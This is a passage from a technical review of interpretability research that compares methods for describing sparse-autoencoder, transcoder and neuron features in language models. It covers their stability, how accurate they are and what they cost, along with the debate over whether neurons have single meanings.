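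The corpus also determines which features can get a score. Of the Pythia features, 258 had at least one activating passage in the Pile, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia and 190 had one in all four corpora. On Apertus, requiring ten activating passages removed about half of the features.

### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check for researchers to run before they treat a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs:

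1. Choose one factor to vary. They recommend the random draw, which is cheap to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that factor.
3. Compute the ICC, which should be at least 0.5.
4. Compute the lift for the top k features, which should be at least 2.

None of their four metrics reaches an ICC of 0.5 across draws in either model. The lift threshold is much easier to meet. With 250 features, two top-ten lists that share only one feature have a lift of 2.6. An analyst who plans to use particular features should therefore also report how many of them recur.

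The check is affordable for a sample of features. The five draws on Pythia took 5,970 calls to language models and about six hours.

Their checklist asks each paper to report:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating passages and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent draws, with an acknowledgement if there was only one
- the explainer's name and version
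- at least one measure of stability

The checklist leaves out the scorer, which the study did not vary. Papers should report it too, because earlier work had found that a smaller scorer gives lower detection and fuzzing scores. The study also covers only one layer of each model and doesn't retrain SAEs with new random seeds, which would change the features themselves.

### From 1.7% to 70% of neurons

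Changing both the explainer and the criterion can produce a much larger difference. Nick Cammarata worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to describe GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4, and on 15 October 2026 he published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* through his current employer, Goodfire. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but that Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample have just one main meaning.

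The 2023 criterion appears in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum. A neuron counted if GPT-4's short description captured more than half of the variance in its activations. The two counts differ in almost every respect:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | All 307,200 | Random sample of 500 |
| Explainer | GPT-4, with a short description | Cammarata, working with current AI tools |
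| Criterion | The description captures over half of the variance | The neuron has one main meaning |
| Result | 5,203 neurons (1.7%) | About 70% |

The criterion matters much more than the smaller sample, since 500 neurons give a margin of error of about four percentage points. Predicted activations need a correlation of about 0.71 with the real ones to capture half of the variance. Suppose a neuron responds mainly to legal language, but only in some contexts that its description doesn't mention. The predictions might have a correlation of 0.5, which captures 25% of the variance. The neuron would fail the 2023 test, yet a person could reasonably judge that it has one main meaning.

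The explainer may matter as much as the texts. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, found words containing "pr", and translated the Bengali. A short description based on a few passages could easily miss that connection.

The two counts alone can't show how much of the increase comes from better explanations and how much from a looser criterion. To separate them, researchers could collect descriptions of the same 500 neurons from GPT-4 and from the newer tools, then judge both sets by both criteria. They could also ask several judges, working from different passages, whether each neuron has one main meaning, and measure how often the judges agree.

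The figure is even larger in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, where Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole seems to be one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. If so, a neuron with a different meaning for each sign would count as two clean poles. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his newsletter, thezvi, against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models as well as different methods.

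### The argument over clean neurons

Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In 2020, he and his co-authors presented one of its neurons as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cats and cars. He now argues that both contain a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

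Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise in a similar way, through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He once favoured superposition, which would mix unrelated concepts, but now thinks that view was mostly a misreading of the evidence.

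Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the outlook for the field. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he objects that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look like mixtures.

The objection is strong because an analyst can nearly always find some description broad enough to cover a neuron's strongest activations. "Do it yourself" and "iy" are related through the neuron's history, but someone who knew only one of these meanings would not predict the other. The V shape is a better description because it predicts responses to pool tables and bullet trains, which "cats and cars" does not, and predicts that rounded objects will not produce them. An analyst could test language neurons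 the same way, by writing the unifying description and checking it on new texts, including ones that fit the description but would not activate the neuron if the description were too broad.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite premise, that neurons in language models commonly respond to several distinct concepts. They also criticize methods that describe a neuron in a single pass, but for missing some of its meanings. Both sides could therefore agree on what activates a neuron and still disagree on whether to count one meaning or three. Counts of interpretable neurons are hard to compare unless they use the same rule for deciding when two meanings are the same.

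Nanda also doubts that clear meanings for single neurons would fully explain a model. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when another neuron is also active. A model could also store some concepts across combinations of neurons even if each neuron had one main meaning, so the counts don't rule out superposition. Cammarata is more hopeful that the whole network will become easier to understand as the work progresses, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He calls it highly speculative to think that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

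*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds to the case for studying neurons directly. It finds that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. That makes neurons practical units for tracing a computation, but a small circuit can still contain neurons whose descriptions are wrong.

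## Describing features from weights and circuits

A description written from activating passages can change with the corpus and the explainer. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues present two methods meant to depend less on both. WeightLens identifies a feature's tokens from the weights of the model and its transcoders, without a corpus or an explainer. CircuitLens still needs both, but it first identifies which tokens caused each activation and hides the rest from the explainer.

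### WeightLens

WeightLens works through the transcoders from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it takes four steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with unusually high products are candidates for activating the feature. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, gives the tokens that the feature promotes.
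2. Multiply the encoder vector by the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers. If a product is unusually high, add the earlier feature's tokens to the candidates.
3. Run the model on each candidate token by itself and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

The threshold for "unusually high" is 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean for tokens, depending on the model, and 3 for earlier features. If the products followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B would pass the threshold of 3 by chance. The third step is meant to remove these features.

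One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B responds to "all". Its strongest direct matches in the vocabulary are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activate it. It also has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 whose matches are "All", "all" and "ALL", so it can inherit the right tokens from that feature. The same connection appears in an attribution graph for "The team completed all", so the model uses it on at least one real prompt.

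The third step can also remove too much. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots, and an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" feeds into it. Neither word activates the layer-3 feature by itself, so WeightLens drops them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature but doesn't help explain its role in code.

### How many features the weights explain

WeightLens found validated tokens for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, the middle layers had the fewest such features, probably because many features there respond only in particular contexts.

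The table compares WeightLens with two sets of descriptions based on activating passages. One set is from Neuronpedia. The other is from MaxAct*, which shows the explainer 15 of the 1,000 passages that activate the feature most strongly. The scores use the four measures from *FADE*, averaged over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B that Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested.

| Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Description faithfulness |
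|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| WeightLens with promoted tokens | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

WeightLens has the highest clarity because a text that contains a validated token will usually activate the feature. Its purity is lower because many features also respond to things that no single token captures, as the plotting feature does. Rewriting the lists with a language model made little difference, so the explainer is optional here.

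These averages can only cover features for which WeightLens found tokens, and those features are easier to describe. Neuronpedia's descriptions also score worse on the other features. The result therefore gives no evidence about how to describe the remaining two thirds of Gemma's features.

WeightLens works only with transcoders, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) applies a similar weight-based method to SAE features. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominate its scores. About 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B meet these criteria. The exact shares mean little because they depend on thresholds set at the median of one layer in each model.

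In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that appear semantic from their decoder vectors rises from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The encoder vectors show the opposite trend. Early features mostly recognise input tokens and late ones mostly predict output tokens, so an analyst who reads only the encoder vectors or only the decoder vectors will miss many features.

Liu and Deng also found features that direct attention in the next layer, a role that a list of tokens cannot describe. Removing a feature with a strong predicted effect on a head's query changed that head's attention far more than removing a comparable feature, with a median ratio of at least 43.

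### CircuitLens

A feature often activates on a word because of something much earlier in the text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the activations of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Most pipelines highlight the word on which a feature activates, so the explainer may have to guess what caused the activation.

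CircuitLens looks for the cause in four steps:

1. **Sample across the whole range.** Sort the passages into 20 bins by how strongly they activate the feature, and draw 100. In a bin of n passages, each has a weight of 1/n^0.9. A bin of 10,000 passages is then only twice as likely to supply the first draw as a bin of ten.
2. **Isolate the context.** For each attention head and earlier token, calculate how much the token contributed to the activation through that head. Keep the outliers and the activating token, and mask everything else. The model can also continue the passage, which shows which new words the feature helped to produce.
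3. **Cluster by shared contributors.** List the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation. Drop contributors that appear in too few passages, compute the Jaccard index between the remaining lists, and group passages with similar lists.
4. **Describe each cluster.** The explainer writes one sentence per cluster from the masked passages, then merges the sentences into a single description.

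The third step is meant for features with several meanings. If most of the passages that activate a feature most strongly share one meaning, an explainer given only those passages will probably miss the others. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 and about three in layers 12 and 21.

### From passages to a pattern

The table shows what CircuitLens keeps from some passages that activate a feature for colour words, with the activating word in bold.

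| Passage | What remains |
|---|---|
| a girl in a knee-length white dress | knee-length **white** dress |
| wearing a white labcoat, with rubber gloves | **white** labcoat … rubber |
| a large black plastic bag | **black** plastic bag |
| a large green box | **green** box |
| the head of a little grey mouse | **grey** |

With the default clustering cutoff of 0.7, CircuitLens puts passages mentioning white clothes in one cluster and those mentioning green or black containers in another. It leaves the passages mentioning a grey mouse, some white flowers and a blue frock as outliers. With a cutoff of 0.8, all the passages form one cluster. Golimblevskaia and colleagues find the single cluster clearer because the passages share earlier features for colours and materials. The default splits one concept into pieces, so the choice of cutoff can also change the feature's description.

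The final description mentions colour adjectives, often for clothing, and material adjectives. Neuronpedia's description is "words describing colors or materials", so tracing the causes added little.

It added more for a feature in layer 21 that activates on "on" and on certain verbs. The feature's main role seems to be producing phrases about what something is based on. When the model continued a passage ending in "conducted on", the feature contributed to the words "the basis of", and after "is proposed", it contributed to "based on". The activating words alone suggest a feature for prepositions or scientific prose.

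### Smaller and larger datasets

Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran CircuitLens on a dataset of 24 million tokens and on the 2.3 billion tokens they used for MaxAct*. The averages again cover ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The CircuitLens descriptions here use both the masked passages and the words the feature helped to produce.

| Method | Tokens | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
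| CircuitLens | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens tokens | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The CircuitLens paper calls its descriptions from the smaller dataset competitive with the baselines. This is fair for clarity, where CircuitLens equals MaxAct* with about 1% of the text, but CircuitLens is well behind on responsiveness and purity. Description faithfulness was between 0.03 and 0.04 for every method.

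The best evidence for CircuitLens comes from comparing it with MaxAct* on the same 2.3 billion tokens. CircuitLens scored higher on clarity in all ten layers and on responsiveness in nine, and the two scored about the same on purity.

The CircuitLens run on the smaller dataset sampled across the whole range of activations, while the run on the larger dataset took only the strongest. Descriptions that also have to cover weak activations may score worse regardless of dataset size. Neuronpedia's scores also suggest that size is not the whole explanation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) puts Neuronpedia's sample at 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If that also applies to these features, Neuronpedia used less text than either CircuitLens run, yet its descriptions scored 0.69 for responsiveness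 and 0.61 for purity.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

A feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

They tested two ways to describe a feature's effect on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's vector by the unembedding matrix, as WeightLens does to find promoted tokens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 short prompts and records which tokens' logits change most. In both cases, an explainer turns the resulting tokens into a description.

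Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts, each written with a different feature amplified, and has to pick the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first.

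| Source of the description | Llama-3.1-8B, MLP SAE | GPT-2 small, residual-stream SAE | GPT-2 small, MLP SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.4 / 49.6 | 44.4 / 44.1 | 39.7 / 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 / 48.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 6.3 / 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 / 53.1 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Explainer sees all three | 62.7 / 51.6 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

The output-based methods do much worse on the input test, and their advantage on the output test is small or absent, though it was clearer for the features in the paper's main comparison. Combining all three sources is safer, since it gives the highest input score in every column here and does at least as well as activating passages on the output test.

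Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate features when no passage in a corpus does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features in Gemma-2-2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no passage in its corpus activated them. Using the tokens and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange, they wrote prompts that activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the features they activated responded to a prompt with just the start-of-text marker and one ordinary token. These features may still do nothing in normal text, even though they are not strictly dead.

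Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not find that adding promoted tokens improved description faithfulness. They suggest that changing one transcoder feature has little effect because other features have similar functions, and that intervening on groups of features would be a better test.

*ADAG* makes such interventions. It groups neurons that respond to the same input tokens and affect the same logits, then uses a language model to describe each group. On eight groups from a circuit for state capitals, the model's descriptions of the output side scored 0.81 on a simulation test, compared with 0.65 for a human expert's. On the input side, both scored about 0.78. The model had an advantage because its descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, chosen with the same scorer.

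A group's label did not always predict its effect. Arora and colleagues examined a prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. But switching off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate to 0%, when its label suggests the rate should have risen.

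### A structured language for descriptions

Another approach keeps the passages and the explainer but limits how the explainer can write. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small language with three basic elements:

- a symbol matches an exact string
- a lexeme matches all forms of a word
- a field matches any member of a category, such as colours

The explainer can put these elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a feature that activates on times followed by "p.m.".

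To test consistency, they described each feature five times from different random samples of its activating passages. The structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that write ordinary English. This tests stability directly but counts only exact matches, and two English sentences can differ by one word and mean the same thing. The method that scored 0% also wrote the longest descriptions, with a median of 139 characters against 41. The structured language probably removes some variation that was only in the wording.

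It also loses some accuracy. The table shows average scores for SAE features in GPT-2 small. Both English methods start from activating passages, but one lists an activation value for every token and the other only marks the activating tokens.

| Description | Clarity | Detection | Purity | Description faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, from activation values | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
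| English, from marked passages | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Structured | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Boggust and colleagues describe the structured language as on par with English. It is on par for clarity, but its descriptions have the lowest purity and description faithfulness of the three.

People seem able to use structured descriptions of features. In a study with 24 AI experts, Boggust and colleagues chose 12 features whose structured and English descriptions were both accurate. Participants read a description and wrote phrases that should activate the feature, plus one near miss that should not. Structured descriptions worked at least as well as English ones for nine of the 12 features. For one of the exceptions, a days-of-the-week feature, the structured description led people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly, while the English one prompted whole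 sentences.

### Cost and quality

The methods need different amounts of text, computation and help from an explainer:

| Method | Text from a corpus | Work for each feature | Explainer calls per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | Look up stored activations | 1 |
| WeightLens | None | Matrix products and a short forward pass per candidate token | 0 |
| CircuitLens | 24 million tokens or more | Forward and backward passes on about 100 passages | 1 per cluster, plus 1 to merge |
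| VocabProj | None | One matrix product | 1 |
| TokenChange | 32 short prompts | A forward pass on each prompt | 1 |

For CircuitLens, storing the activations took about 5 hours on one A100 GPU, and analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took another 8 hours. Tracing a feature's effect on 15 new words adds an estimated 12 hours per 1,000 features, because each extra word needs its own forward and backward pass. At these rates, analysing the inputs of all of the roughly 426,000 transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B would take about 3,400 GPU-hours, and also tracing their effects on 15 new words would bring the total to about 8,500.

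The explainer is cheap by comparison. One structured description costs about $0.0002 with GPT-4o-mini, and the two English methods cost about the same. Describing all of Gemma's transcoder features at that price would cost about $430, even with five calls per feature. CircuitLens is therefore best reserved for features that matter to a particular analysis, such as those left in a pruned attribution graph.

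Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing every MLP neuron in Gemma-2-2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with activating passages and 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj, about 140 times fewer. They give a lower figure for TokenChange, 9.9 × 10¹³, but this appears to be a mistake. By their formula, that figure covers only about 8,000 tokens in total, while TokenChange uses 1,024 tokens for each feature. Describing all of the model's roughly 240,000 neurons this way would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, far more than using activating passages, so TokenChange takes little compute only for a small number of features.

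For a first pass over a whole dictionary, WeightLens is the best choice where it applies, because it gives clear descriptions without a corpus or an explainer. VocabProj covers every feature with little compute, but it has low input scores, so its descriptions are a poor guide to what activates a feature.

### Whether the descriptions are more robust

For the features it covers, WeightLens produces descriptions that don't depend on a corpus or explainer. Given the same weights and thresholds, it always returns the same tokens. But some of those weights come from a transcoder. If transcoders vary between training runs as SAEs do, retraining the transcoder could change the tokens or remove the feature.

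A method can also depend on a corpus in training but not need one when it is used. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models to describe an SAE feature from its decoder vector alone. The models were trained on 12,000 to 48,000 Neuronpedia descriptions, which are based on activating passages, so any systematic faults in those descriptions can carry over to the new ones.

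Meng and colleagues also used Neuronpedia's descriptions to judge the results. On new features with the most reliable reference descriptions, the 27-billion-parameter version's descriptions agreed with the reference 56.1% of the time in layer 16 and 24.5% of the time in layer 53. A 1-billion-parameter version reached at most 17.1%. They acknowledge that agreement with these references does not establish that a description is correct.

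The evidence that CircuitLens is more robust is indirect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared its average scores on two datasets and found them considerably lower on the smaller one, which had 24 million tokens. They did not run MaxAct* on that dataset, so it is unclear whether its scores would have fallen further. Adding WeightLens tokens raised the scores on the smaller dataset, but they did not test this combination on the larger one, so they cannot show that it narrows the gap between the datasets. They also did not resample the passages to check whether each feature kept its description.

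CircuitLens simplifies the explainer's task but calls the explainer more often. Golimblevskaia and colleagues did not test a second explainer. Boggust and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, and the clarity of structured descriptions hardly changed (0.69 and 0.68). Clarity for the English method that uses activation values rose from 0.45 to 0.59. They changed the scorer at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explainer.

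The scores depend on both a corpus and a language model, even for WeightLens. Purity varied so much between random draws in tests by van der Ben and colleagues that a difference like 0.64 versus 0.62 is weak evidence. Those tests did not cover clarity, where CircuitLens has its largest advantage.

Researchers could directly test whether CircuitLens is more robust than MaxAct* by running both on several separate samples of 24 million tokens, with at least two explainers, and scoring every description on the same held-out passages. If CircuitLens is more robust, its descriptions of a given feature should agree more often across samples and explainers, and their scores should vary less.
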